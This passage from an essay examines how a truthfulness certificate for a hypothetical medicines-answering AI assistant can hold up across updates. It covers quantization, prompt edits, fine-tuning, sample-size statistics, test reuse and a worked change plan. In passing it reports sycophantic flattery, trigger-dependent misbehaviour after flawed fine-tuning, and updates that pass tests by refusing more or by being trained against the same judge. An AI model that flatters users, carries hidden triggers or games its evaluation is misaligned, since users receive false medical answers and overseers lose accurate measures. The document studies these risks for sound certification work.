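But a loss that an engineer would call negligible can push a system past its certificate's limit. The largest Qwen3 model lost roughly 2% of its performance at 4 bits. If the medicines assistant lost 2% of its correct answers, its false-answer rate would rise from 4.0% to 5.9%, above the 5% its certificate allows.

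The assistant might lose less than that, because it reads its answers from leaflets instead of recalling them. But reduced precision can also affect reading. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested whether models could report the latest of several successive values for the same item. At 4 bits, all three models tested were less accurate, and their wrong answers were more often outdated values. Two of the three also had a smaller problem at 8 bits. The effect reversed when the items were arbitrary instead of meaningful, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain it.

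Suppose a regulator has lowered a drug's maximum dose, and the assistant's search returns both the old and the new leaflet. A 4-bit model might be more likely to report the old dose. A certifier can test for this only if the sample includes questions about recently changed facts.

### Rewriting the system prompt

A new system prompt does not change the model's weights, and the operator can reverse it within minutes. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to limit flattery until it could restore the earlier version of the model.

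Editing a system prompt can also make a model less truthful. Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct three of their models to be warm, instead of training them on warm replies. Accuracy fell again, although the losses were smaller and varied more between models and tasks. It fell most when users stated mistaken beliefs, by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

Harmless rewording seems to matter much less. Fu and colleagues put eighteen instructions before their true-or-false questions, some asking for honesty, some neutral and some telling the model to lie. The models' accuracy stayed fairly stable when they were asked to be honest or given a neutral instruction, and often collapsed when they were told to lie. No operator would tell a medicines assistant to lie, so the stability under honest and neutral instructions is the more relevant result. However, the models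 gave only one-word verdicts, and written answers leave more room for error.

An instruction to be brief could make a model's answers less truthful. In the warmth experiments, error rates were about 0.3 points lower for every extra 100 characters of answer length. This is only a correlation, but if length were the cause, cutting answers from 800 characters to 200 would add about two points to the error rate. A short answer about a medicine may also leave out a condition it needs to be true.

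The effect of a new prompt varies but is easy to test. The certifier can ask the assistant the same questions with the old and new prompts, keeping everything else fixed. The test should include users who are upset and users who are wrong, because the losses were largest with them.

### Changing the documents or adding web search

New documents can make a system more or less truthful. A search tool seemed to help Claude 4.5 Opus a great deal on the FACTS Leaderboard, but contradictory abstracts made models less accurate in Javadi and colleagues' experiments. Expanding a collection may therefore make answers less accurate, especially if the operator adds new leaflets without removing the old ones.

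After a document update, the certifier can focus on the questions for which the search now returns different passages. A targeted test is therefore more trustworthy after a document update than after any change to the model's weights.

With live web search, other people can change the assistant's source material at any time. The assistant might pass its test in September, then in October find a new page with a false story about a contaminated batch of insulin. Because the operator hasn't released an update, nothing triggers a new test. Limiting the search to a few official sites would reduce the problem. If the operator allows the open web, the certifier would have to keep testing the assistant on false claims currently in circulation.

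### Replacing the language model

A new base model can bring all the kinds of change described above at once. Its developer may have used new training data, trained it to respond in a different style and altered its numerical precision, often without telling the operator which of these it changed.

In an early and much-discussed comparison, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, they found that the versions differed substantially, with some results better and others worse. Part of the apparent decline came from the grading. The newer versions' code seemed less likely to run, but it performed better once the researchers corrected its superficial formatting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later objected that people had confused a change in behaviour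 with a loss of capability.

The distinction between behaviour and underlying capability matters less for a truthfulness certificate, because users encounter only the behaviour. The grading problem still applies, however. If a new model laid out its answers differently and this confused an automated judge, the certifier could record a decline that hadn't happened or miss one that had. Pharmacists grading the answers would be less easily misled by the layout.

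Newer models can also score worse than older ones. GPT 5.1 scored below GPT 5 on the FACTS Leaderboard, though perhaps partly because of its settings. It did much worse even when answering from supplied documents, the task closest to the medicines assistant's. A new model could also improve on neutral questions but get worse under pressure, which would fit the pattern Ren and colleagues found in models trained with more compute.

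Developers generally intend replacements as improvements, and many probably are. None of this means that replacements usually make a system less truthful. But a certifier can't tell from the version number whether the false-answer rate will rise or fall, or for which drugs, so it isn't obvious what a targeted test should cover.

### When the facts change and the system doesn't

An answer can also become false without any change to the system. Suppose official changes to product information make 0.3% of the assistant's true answers false each month. If its false-answer rate started at 4.0%, it would pass 5% during the fourth month. The real pace would depend on the drugs and the questions users ask, but a certifier could estimate it from the regulator's record of label changes.

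A frozen system predictably becomes less truthful as facts change, since a change only occasionally makes a wrong answer right. Some outdated answers do more harm than others. Regulators often revise a label because they have learned of a danger, so the outdated answers are likely to include some of the most important ones.

Repeating the original test won't reveal that answers have gone out of date if the certifier also reuses the original answer key. Suppose that 20 of the assistant's 1,920 true answers have since gone out of date. A certifier using the old key would still count 80 false answers, although there are now 100. If the operator then loads the new leaflets and the assistant corrects all 20, the certifier would mark the corrections as mistakes and count 100 false answers, although the update had reduced the real number to 80.

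How the operator updates the system also matters. Fine-tuning the model on the new facts can damage its answers about other facts, as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the outdated leaflets carries less risk, provided the old versions are gone.

### Which effects a certifier can predict

These verdicts apply to a system like the medicines assistant. In the last column, "indirect" means the verdict is based on related experiments or on how the system works, not on before-and-after tests of that change.

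| Change | Effect on truthfulness | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on facts the model already knows | Little loss, sometimes an improvement | Small and fairly predictable | Consistent, but mostly from small models |
| Fine-tuning on new facts | About 15 points lost on old facts in one experiment; about 2 with self-distillation | Appears outside the new facts; a whole-domain test can find it | Good for small models, thin for large ones |
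| Narrow fine-tuning on flawed examples | Broad misbehaviour, sometimes only after a trigger | Liable to appear where a targeted test would not look | Good for misbehaviour in general, thin for false statements |
| Training for warmth or approval | Error rates up by about 7 points on average | Appears where standard tests do not look | One strong experiment and one incident without error rates |
| 8-bit precision | Close to zero on average | Small and predictable, except perhaps in very small models | Good for benchmarks, thin for written answers |
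| 4-bit precision | From almost nothing to large losses, depending on model and method | Variable but detectable | Good |
| 3-bit precision or lower | Often large, especially for factual knowledge | Variable but detectable | Good |
| New system prompt | Little from neutral rewording; up to 14 points lost from a request for warmth | Variable but detectable | Thin |
| New documents in a fixed collection | Better or worse, depending on the documents | Variable but detectable | Indirect |
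| Live web search | Changes whenever the web does | Liable to appear after the test | Indirect |
| New base model | Better or worse, by many points | Liable to appear where a targeted test would not look | Comparisons of model versions, not of whole assistants |
| Several changes in one release | Can be harmful even if each change looked good alone | Liable to appear where separate tests would not look | Thin: one well-documented incident |
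| No change to the system, but new facts in the world | A gradual rise in false answers | Predictable in direction; detectable only with a current answer key | Indirect |

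## Testing one update, and testing many in a row

A test catches a harmful update only if it contains enough questions. When the error rate is as low as the medicines assistant's 4%, the test can need more than the 2,000 questions used for the original certificate. Testing a series of updates takes even more questions, because small losses in accuracy add up, as do the small risks of a wrong test result.

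### Two standards for a new version

After an update, the certifier can check whether the new version's false-answer rate is below the certificate's limit of 5%. It can also run a non-inferiority test, as makers do under the FDA's plans, to check that the new version isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin.

The two tests can give different results. The original evaluation measured a false-answer rate of 4.0%, but the true rate could have been as high as 4.8%. If it was, an update that added 0.9 points could pass a test with a one-point margin and still raise the rate to 5.7%. If the old version's true rate was 2%, a new version at 4% would meet the limit while giving twice as many false answers.

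Only the test against the limit supports what the certificate says, but a certifier may want both tests because people who rely on the old version also need protection from a sudden decline. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) explains why using both doesn't require a stricter pass mark in each. An update that breaks one of the two rules has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that rule, whatever happens in the other test.

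### How many questions each test needs

The certifier must choose how often the test may wrongly pass an update whose true rate is exactly at the limit, here 5%, and how often it should pass an update that is good enough, here 80%. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. The corresponding values from the standard normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842.

If the new version's true rate is 4%, showing that it is below 5% takes:

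(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² / 0.01² ≈ 2,740 questions

The original test was smaller than this. With 2,000 questions, an assistant with a true rate of 4% would pass only about two times in three.

The number of questions rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit:

| True false-answer rate | Questions needed to show it is below 5% |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | 630 |
| 3.5% | 1,170 |
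| 4.0% | 2,740 |
| 4.5% | 11,400 |

A developer who wants cheap checks should therefore keep the rate well below the limit.

For the non-inferiority test, suppose that both versions have a true rate of 4% and that the certifier wants to exclude a worsening of one point. If it puts different questions to each version, it needs:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² ≈ 4,750 questions per version

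If both versions answer the same questions, the calculation depends on how many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When 4% change, as in the earlier example of two versions that shared half their errors, the certifier needs:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.04 / 0.01² ≈ 2,470 questions

Pairing, which means testing both versions on the same questions, prevents either from getting an easier set by luck. But it requires the certifier to keep the old version running, which may be difficult if a supplier retires the model.

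Even the paired test needs more questions than the original evaluation. A certifier that could run only 300 paired questions a month could reliably rule out a worsening of about 2.9 points or more, but not a smaller one. An update that really improves the assistant is easier to pass, and about 1,100 paired questions would be enough if it lowered the rate by half a point.

### Why finding no harm isn't enough

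A developer might propose a less demanding rule, that it release an update unless a test shows the new version is significantly worse. A smaller test makes release easier under this rule because it is less likely to detect a decline. Suppose the developer asks each version 200 different questions and finds 8 false answers from the old version and 14 from the new one. The difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, so the update passes, although the results are compatible with a rise of more than six percentage points in the false-answer rate.

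Zhang and colleagues simulated the problem with an update that lowered the score on one group of questions by 2.2 points, more than the 2 points they allowed. Each group had 512 questions. With a single group, the harmful update passed the "no detected harm" rule in 92.7% of trials. With 32 groups, it passed in 99.7%, because the usual correction for running many tests made harm even harder to detect. The update passed a non-inferiority test in fewer than 3% of trials in both cases.

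But a non-inferiority test on too few questions also blocks good updates. In a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues proposed updated networks that averaged about 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the original. None passed, because the test required accuracy on every digit to stay within three points of its old level, and there were only 35 to 37 test images per digit. A certifier that sets separate margins for contraindications, dosage and interactions will have the same problem unless it collects enough questions on each.

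### Where a certifier can save

Targeting can reduce the number of test questions most when the certifier knows which answers an update could affect. If new leaflets are relevant to 15% of users' questions, the certifier needs only about 370 of the 2,470 paired questions, plus a small sample from the other topics as a safeguard. Targeting doesn't reduce the number for a fine-tune, because a fine-tune could change any answer.

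The pharmacists also don't have to grade pairs of answers that make the same claims, since the update can't have changed whether those claims are true. If 70% of the pairs matched, they would grade about 740 pairs instead of 2,470. Someone would still have to check that a rewording hadn't dropped a condition.

Automated judges can further reduce the amount of human grading. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026), a model judges both versions' answers to every question, and people grade a random selection. The difference between the human and model grades on that selection is then used to correct the model's overall estimate. For example, if the judge estimates that the new version is 1.0 point worse, but overstates the decline by 0.6 points on the human-graded answers, the corrected estimate would be a decline of 0.4 points.

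How much human grading this saves depends on the judge's accuracy. Zhou, Xie and Liu cite a proof that the correction saves at most half of the grading if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses. The judge on the FACTS Leaderboard caught 78% of contradictory answers and wrongly flagged 18% of the others. A judge with those error rates would save less than a tenth of the pharmacists' work in estimating a 4% rate. One that caught 90% and wrongly flagged 2% would save somewhat more than half.

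Giving the pharmacists mostly the answers that the judge is unsure about can backfire. Zhou, Xie and Liu found that, under the standard version of this approach, the number of human grades needed went up as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. People almost never see the answers the judge is sure about, so each one they grade has to represent many others. A single confident mistake by the judge could therefore overturn the result, and the test has to allow for that even if it never happens.

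The certifier can also grade fewer answers by stopping early. With an ordinary test, checking after every hundred answers and stopping at the first pass would give an unacceptable update repeated chances to pass by luck. Zhou, Xie and Liu's method avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets against the claim that the update is unacceptable. The certifier starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each graded answer. If the update is unacceptable, the bets don't favour the certifier, and its chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. It can therefore check as often as it likes and pass the update once it has 20 units.

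### Losses and risks that add up

If each of ten updates raises the medicines assistant's false-answer rate by half a percentage point, the rate goes from 4% to 9%. Statisticians who study drug trials call this cumulative drift "bio-creep", after a series of drugs that are each slightly worse than the last.

With a half-point margin, an update that is half a point worse passes a sound test only 5% of the time. If the margin is one point and the test uses 2,470 paired questions, the same update passes about a third of the time. A developer who proposed thirty such updates could then expect to release about ten, and each release would comply with the rules.

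The chances of error also add up. Suppose ten updates are unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing its test. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

After 50 such updates, it would be 92%. This is a worst case, since some updates will be improvements and very bad ones are less likely to pass. But the certifier can't know in advance which kind a developer will propose.

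### Fixed references and error budgets

One way to prevent drift is to compare every update with the original version. A version that meets the standard can then be at most one margin worse than the original, however many updates came before it. The certificate's 5% limit works similarly because it stays the same for every version.

A fixed reference doesn't protect improvements, though. If earlier updates have brought the false-answer rate down to 2%, a later one could raise it to 4% and the new version would still be as good as the original. To prevent this, the certifier also has to compare the new version with the better versions in between.

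The chances of error add up over repeated tests, even with a fixed reference. An error budget limits the total risk by giving each test a share of it. For a total risk of 5% over ten updates, the certifier could allow each test 0.5%. Testing a version with a true rate of 4% against the 5% limit would then take about 5,280 questions instead of 2,740. With only 2,740, the version would pass 42% of the time instead of 80%, so most updates that kept the assistant at its present standard would fail.

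An equal split works only if the number of updates is known in advance. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use a budget that never runs out:

share for update number *r* = total risk × 6 / (π² × r²)

The shares get smaller so quickly that they never add up to more than the total. With a total of 5%, the first update gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. The tenth test would need about 8,300 questions.

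Sun and colleagues tried their method on an AI agent that decides whether one version of a medicine delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as another. They wanted to limit how often the agent falsely claimed that the two were equivalent. A language model proposed one update to the agent in each of ten rounds, and they repeated this process 20 times. Without checks, every run released a version whose error rate exceeded the 5% limit, and the highest rate was 9.8%. With their method, no run exceeded the limit, and the final agents had 82% of the statistical power of those chosen with almost exact knowledge of the error rates.

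They suggest using the method with the FDA's change control plans. But they test it on simulated studies, where the right answer is known, so a larger test takes only more computing time. The medicines certifier has to pay pharmacists to establish what is true.

### Feng, Emerson and Simon's study of bio-creep

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what would happen if the FDA let a fixed rule approve updates without further review. The FDA had proposed change protocols in a discussion paper that year but hadn't specified how the tests should work.

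They simulated diagnostic software that sorts patients into two groups, and measured its sensitivity and specificity. An acceptable update could lose up to five percentage points on one measure, provided it improved on the other. They compared six policies:

- approve every update
- approve nothing after the original
- test each update against the last approved version
- test each update against the original version
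- limit the expected number of bad approvals in any period of 15 time steps
- limit bad approvals in proportion to proven improvements

Both policies that control errors require a new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. The comparisons start with the oldest version and stop at the first failure. Each new round of tests uses part of an error budget, which the developer recovers once those tests are more than 15 steps old. The last policy also increases the budget when a version proves better than the previous best. Approval alone doesn't increase it, because a developer could then gain a larger budget by alternating between two equally good versions.

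The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. These are the average results for sensitivity; specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, proposals steadily worse | Final sensitivity, proposals rise and fall | Average sensitivity over time, retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
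| Compare with last approved | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Limit in proportion to improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update looked acceptable, but after two updates the software was worse on both measures. Performance declined consistently when the policy compared each proposed update only with the last approved version. That policy approved about nine updates over 200 time steps, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%.

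In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time steps and then alternately got worse and better. The policy of comparing them only with the original now failed, because versions that had lost most of the earlier gains were still better than a weak original. In the worst 15-step period, this policy made an average of 6.3 bad approvals. The two error-controlling policies made none in either simulation.

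In the third simulation, the developer retrained the software on a growing set of data, so most updates were good. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but the error-controlling ones took longer to reach it. Their average sensitivity over the whole period was almost ten percentage points lower than under blind approval. Patients would have had to use the older, less accurate versions while evidence for the new ones accumulated.

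When every proposal was a large improvement, controlling errors sacrificed less performance. According to the study's text, the final version under the proportional policy was about 4 points behind the one produced by comparing each proposal with the last approved version. But the results table shows that the final versions performed almost identically, and that the proportional policy's average over time was only 1.3 points lower.

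These results support comparing a new version with more than one earlier version, but the policies would need much more data to work for the medicines certificate, because a one-point tolerance on an error rate of 4% is far tighter than a five-point tolerance on a sensitivity of 79%. Feng and colleagues also concluded that their two error-controlling policies couldn't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance over time. They suggested that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, much like the periodic check proposed in CERRE's paper, and use an automatic policy in between.

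### When the patients or the facts change

The 2019 policies assume the population stays the same. In one simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, the policy that limited bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for software that never changed. Updates that looked better in testing were worse later.

Jean Feng returned to this problem in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), noting that the 2019 guarantees hold only for unchanging data. Online learning methods allow for change, but she criticised their error bounds as too wide to be useful over realistic periods. The bounds guard against the worst possible change, as if an opponent had chosen it to defeat the policy. They also compare the software only with the best available sequence of updates, which could itself be poor.

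Feng assumed instead that conditions change by no more than a known amount at each step. Her method runs several approval policies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The software can also withhold a prediction, for a fixed penalty. This option makes the guarantee possible because the software can withhold predictions more often when every version performs badly, which keeps the average loss below the penalty plus a small margin.

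In four simulations, two with changing conditions and two without, no single policy was always best. The fullest version of Feng's method matched or beat the best one each time. In a test of predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews, it did almost as well as the best policy. Avoiding updates wouldn't have been safe in that test either, since the average error of a model left unchanged from January 2008 grew steadily from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over ten years.

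For the medicines assistant, declining would mean telling the user to ask a pharmacist. The method needs a fresh batch of correctly graded cases at every step, and Feng acknowledged that these are hard to obtain. It also bounds an average over the whole period, whereas the certificate is about the version in use now.

### Why old test questions lose their value

Since grading is expensive, a certifier will be tempted to use the same 2,000 questions for every update. The first result is sound if the developer hasn't seen the questions. After that, the developer can keep the changes that scored well and drop the others, and some of the changes it keeps will have scored well only by luck on those questions. This can happen even if the developer sees only the scores.

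Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by testing 100 candidate updates, all slightly worse than the rules allowed. When they released every candidate that passed an ordinary test at the 5% level, at least one harmful update got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The candidates' scores were independent, but real versions of one assistant share many errors, so repeated testing would probably increase harmful releases less in practice. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a developer who repairs a failed update treat the next test as a new attempt and use new data.

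A fixed test set can also miss problems because it is too narrow. In Sun and colleagues' medicine example, a fixed benchmark let through versions above the error limit in 20% of runs because it didn't include the situations where those versions failed. In their other example, about launching features in a shopping app, a fixed benchmark let none through because it happened to cover every situation where the harmful updates failed.

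Two methods published in 2015, the reusable holdout and the Ladder, make it safer to use the same test data many times. Both limit how much each result reveals about the data. The Ladder, designed for machine-learning competitions, gives a competitor a new score only if it clearly beats their previous best. Feng and colleagues point out that such methods can't assess an update that uses information missing from the old test data. Similarly, an old set of questions about medicines can't test answers about drugs approved after it was written.

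The FDA has also funded research on the problem, including *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested a method for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and check the results on the same benchmark. With other methods, up to 20.7% of the modifications the agents adopted weren't real improvements. The new method reduced this to zero, and the agents' final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. That is a much smaller loss than in some of Feng and colleagues' simulations, though the tasks were very different.

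For the medicines certificate, new questions are the simplest protection. Users supply them for free, and the pharmacists would have to grade the new version's answers anyway. Reusing questions mainly saves regrading answers that haven't changed, and even those need to be checked again if the product information has changed.

### Keeping the judge of truth steady

If a model grades the answers, a change in that model can look like a change in the assistant. A certifier can correct for a judge's known errors with this formula:

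true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

At a true rate of 4%, the FACTS judge flags 20.4% of the answers, and the formula correctly gives 4%. If the judge's supplier then updates it and the false-alarm rate falls from 18% to 16%, the judge flags only 18.5% of the same answers. If the certifier doesn't know about the update and still uses the old figures, the formula gives 0.8%, which makes the assistant seem more truthful even though its answers haven't changed.

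The certifier should therefore fix the judge's model version, instructions and settings for as long as it compares results. Sun and colleagues similarly require the systems they validate in full to run on a fixed snapshot of any hosted model. The judge's reference documents, however, must stay current, or the judge will mark correct new answers as false.

A fixed judge can still make different mistakes about a new version of the assistant. If an update made the assistant's answers shorter and easier to check, the false-alarm rate could fall just as it did when the supplier changed the judge. The judge might also favour a version that resembles it, as Goel and colleagues found. Zhou, Xie and Liu warn that a judge can overstate an update's benefit if the judge shares the biases of the signal the developer used to create the update. This could easily happen if the developer trained the assistant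 to score well with the same judge.

The certifier therefore has to recalibrate the judge after each update, using a random sample of the new answers that pharmacists have also graded. Recalibrating a poor judge can take more grading than the judge saves. Measuring an 18% false-alarm rate to within one point takes about 5,700 graded answers, twice as many as the pharmacists would need to test the assistant without a judge. Measuring a 2% rate equally precisely would take about 750.

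If a supplier plans to retire the judge's model, the certifier should run the old and new judges on the same pharmacist-graded answers while the old one is still available. The certifier can then measure how the new judge's errors differ before using it to assess another update.

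## A change plan for a truthfulness certificate, worked through

This change plan for the medicines assistant is hypothetical. No certifier offers one like it, and a real certifier would have to agree on the limits and pass marks with the operator and pharmacists.

The certificate's claim remains that at most 5% of answers to the public's questions about prescription medicines, in English, contain a false statement. As in an FDA plan, each permitted change has its own limits and test. Before building a new version, the operator tells the certifier which class of change it is making and which questions it expects the change to affect. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that developers publish a digital fingerprint of a similar declaration before training starts, so that nobody can later rewrite it to match the update's actual effects.

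### What each test has to measure

A random sample contains too few questions on the subject of a small update. If an update concerns drugs that account for 2% of users' questions, a random sample of 2,500 questions includes only about 50 on those drugs. The update could make a tenth of those answers wrong, and the five extra errors would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation between samples. Each test therefore includes a targeted set of questions.

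The certifier also needs a random sample of the whole domain, to catch changes the developer didn't intend. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical exam questions and tested it on multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. Fine-tuning changed 9.9% of the model's answers outside medicine, and only a third of all the changed answers were medical. Average accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, although 7.7% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. A targeted test would have missed these changes, and the average accuracy doesn't show them.

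High-stakes questions need separate results because the overall rate counts every error equally. In this plan the high-stakes questions are those about contraindications, which make up a quarter of the total. A real plan would probably add questions about overdoses and dangerous interactions.

Finally, the certifier has to check that the assistant hasn't passed by refusing to answer. Suppose an update would give 115 false answers to 2,500 questions if it declined as often as the certified version, but it declines 200 more, including 30 it would have got wrong. Its false answers fall to 85, or 3.4%, and it easily meets the 5% limit. If the certified version declined 3% of questions, the update declines 11%. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that proposes no policy, also counts excessive refusal as a failure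 in its suggested tests, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by the consultancy Innolitics.

The whole-domain test puts 2,500 new questions, drawn at random from users' questions, to the certified version and the new one. Both read the current documents, and pharmacists grade the answers. The new version passes if, with 95% confidence:

- its false-answer rate is below 5%
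- its rate is less than one percentage point worse than the certified version's
- its rate on contraindications is less than three points worse
- its refusal rate has risen by less than two points, counting evasive answers as refusals

The three-point margin is loose because it would let the error rate on contraindications rise from 7% to almost 10%. A margin of 1.5 points would need about 1,900 contraindication questions, three times as many as the sample contains. To partly compensate, pharmacists read every newly wrong answer and report any that could cause serious harm.

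### Six classes of change

In the table, "standard marks" means the four conditions of the whole-domain test.

| Change | Limit | Test | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly document refresh | Current official product information only; the operator removes old versions the same day | 300 questions on changed leaflets; one on each changed warning, contraindication or dose; 200 from the whole domain | At most 15 false answers in the 300 and 14 in the 200; at most 25 refusals in the 500; for each drug, no false answer on its safety changes | For the affected drugs, the assistant only links to the leaflet until the operator fixes the fault |
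| Rewording the system prompt | Same tasks and tools; no request for a new tone or length | Whole-domain test; 500 questions from worried or mistaken users | Standard marks; less than three points worse on the 500 | The old prompt stays |
| Lower numerical precision | From 16 bits to 8, by one named method | Whole-domain test; 500 questions on recently changed facts | Standard marks; less than three points worse on the 500 | The old precision stays |
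| Fine-tuning on named data | Same base model; pharmacists check the data first; two attempts a year | Whole-domain test; 500 questions on the subject and on drugs with similar names | Standard marks; less than three points worse on the 500 | The operator discards the version; a repaired one counts as a new attempt and needs new questions |
| New base model | Outside the plan | Full re-evaluation | As for a new certificate | The old model stays, or the certificate ends |
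| New topic or language | Outside the plan | Separate evaluation of the new domain; whole-domain test of the old one | As for a new certificate; standard marks in the old domain | The new domain stays uncertified, or the operator withdraws the change |

The document refresh needs only a partial retest because the certifier can see which questions now bring up different passages. If 15 of 300 answers are false, the true error rate on the changed leaflets could be nearly 8%, but if those leaflets account for 5% of users' questions, that would add only about 0.2 points to the overall rate. An assistant that was as accurate as before would give more than 15 false answers by chance in about one refresh in seven. If there are more than 15, the operator can't keep the old leaflets, which may lack a new warning, so the assistant links users to the new leaflets instead of answering. If a refresh brought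 100 safety changes, an assistant with a 4% error rate would get about four wrong and would almost never get them all right. The rule on safety changes therefore applies to each drug separately, and only the drugs the assistant got wrong would be reduced to a link. If 15 or more of the 200 random answers are false, the certifier runs the whole-domain test. This would happen in fewer than two months in a hundred if the true error rate were still 4%, and in nearly two months in three if it had doubled.

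Prompt edits and 8-bit precision could change any answer, but most answers should make the same claims as before. Pharmacists therefore grade only the pairs that differ, and the certifier adds the measured change to the original rate. Suppose a prompt edit spoils 14 of the 2,500 answers and corrects 11. The rate has risen by about 0.1 points. The original estimate of 4.0% has a standard error of 0.44 points and the estimated change has one of 0.20, so the upper bound in percentage points is:

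4.0 + 0.1 + 1.645 × √(0.44² + 0.20²) ≈ 4.9

The edit passes. The method is safe only while the original rate remains a fair estimate, so the certifier needs a fully graded sample at least once a year. After a fine-tune, the certifier uses the fine-tuned version and its newly measured rate as the baseline for later prompt edits. A prompt that asks for a new tone or length goes through the fine-tuning test, and so does a reduction to 4 bits, because either could change many more answers. A reduction below 4 bits requires a full re-evaluation.

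Fine-tuning is allowed even though nobody can predict the result, because the certifier tests it. Pharmacists have to grade all 2,500 of the new version's answers. They also check a sample of the training data beforehand, because the test could miss a fault that appears only after a particular trigger. The developer can improve its chances of passing with what Usama and Qadir call anchoring, an extra penalty during training for departing from the old model's answers to other questions. Anchoring reduced the share of answers that changed outside medicine from 9.9% to 3.3%, or to 1.4% with a heavier penalty, but it also reduced the improvement in medicine from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

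A new base model ends the certificate because no limit on the change would justify a smaller test. The MHRA, the British medicines regulator, held a workshop on change plans in February 2026. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the delegates' views, which aren't the regulator's policy. The delegates discussed a language-model tool that summarises patients' notes. They thought a plan could probably cover small prompt edits, but they wanted structured evaluation of added documents and expected a new version of the underlying model to fall outside a plan in most cases. The medicines plan ranks these changes by risk in the same order.

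The operator's supplier might also replace the model without asking. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks for suggestions on how device makers could detect and respond to such changes, including through contracts and technical controls, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The medicines plan requires a contract under which the supplier keeps the model version fixed and gives notice before changing it. If the supplier replaces the model anyway, the certificate doesn't cover the replacement.

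Adding a topic or language leaves the original claim intact as long as the change doesn't affect the old domain, but it easily could. Usama and Qadir examined public fine-tuned models, including a Russian-language adaptation that changed 14.1% of the original model's answers to English questions. If the operator adds Spanish by fine-tuning the same model, the new version has to pass the whole-domain test in English and a separate evaluation in Spanish.

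### Two fine-tuning updates

Suppose the operator fine-tunes the assistant on questions and answers about blood-pressure drugs, and later makes a separate version trained on diabetes drugs. For simplicity, assume the certified version gives 100 false answers in each test of 2,500 questions.

| | Blood-pressure update | Diabetes update |
|---|---|---|
| Answers corrected | 50 | 45 |
| Answers spoiled | 45 | 60 |
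| False answers | 95 (3.8%) | 115 (4.6%) |
| Upper bound on the rate | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Change from the certified version | 0.2 points better | 0.6 points worse |
| Upper bound on the worsening | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Result on these two marks | Pass | Fail |

The blood-pressure update makes 45 answers worse, but the operator may release it if it also passes the checks on contraindications, refusals and the targeted questions. The pharmacists still read those 45 answers, because some users may have relied on the old versions.

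The diabetes update is harder for a developer to accept, because 4.6% is below the limit and a worsening of 0.6 points is within the margin. The upper bounds are:

rate: 0.046 + 1.645 × √(0.046 × 0.954 / 2,500) ≈ 0.053

worsening: (60 − 45) / 2,500 + 1.645 × √(60 + 45) / 2,500 ≈ 0.013

The true rate could therefore be above 5%, and the true worsening could be more than one point. The test hasn't shown that the update is bad. If the true rate is 4.6%, the certifier would need about 18,000 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5%. The certified version stays in use, and the operator can repair the update or abandon it.

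Because of this strictness, an update that left the average unchanged would pass both marks only about two times in three. One that lowered the true rate to 3.5% would pass them more than 95% of the time. The plan therefore favours updates that make the assistant more truthful over those that add a feature and leave its truthfulness unchanged.

### Two permitted changes at once

Changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the assistant to answer questions about common drugs from memory, which it does correctly at 16 bits. An 8-bit version of the certified assistant also passes, because it reads its answers from the leaflets. If the operator makes both changes, an 8-bit model will answer from memory, which neither test covered.

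In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), IMDRF, an international group of medical device regulators, agrees with the FDA that makers should assess their changes together as well as separately. But nobody could test every possible combination of changes.

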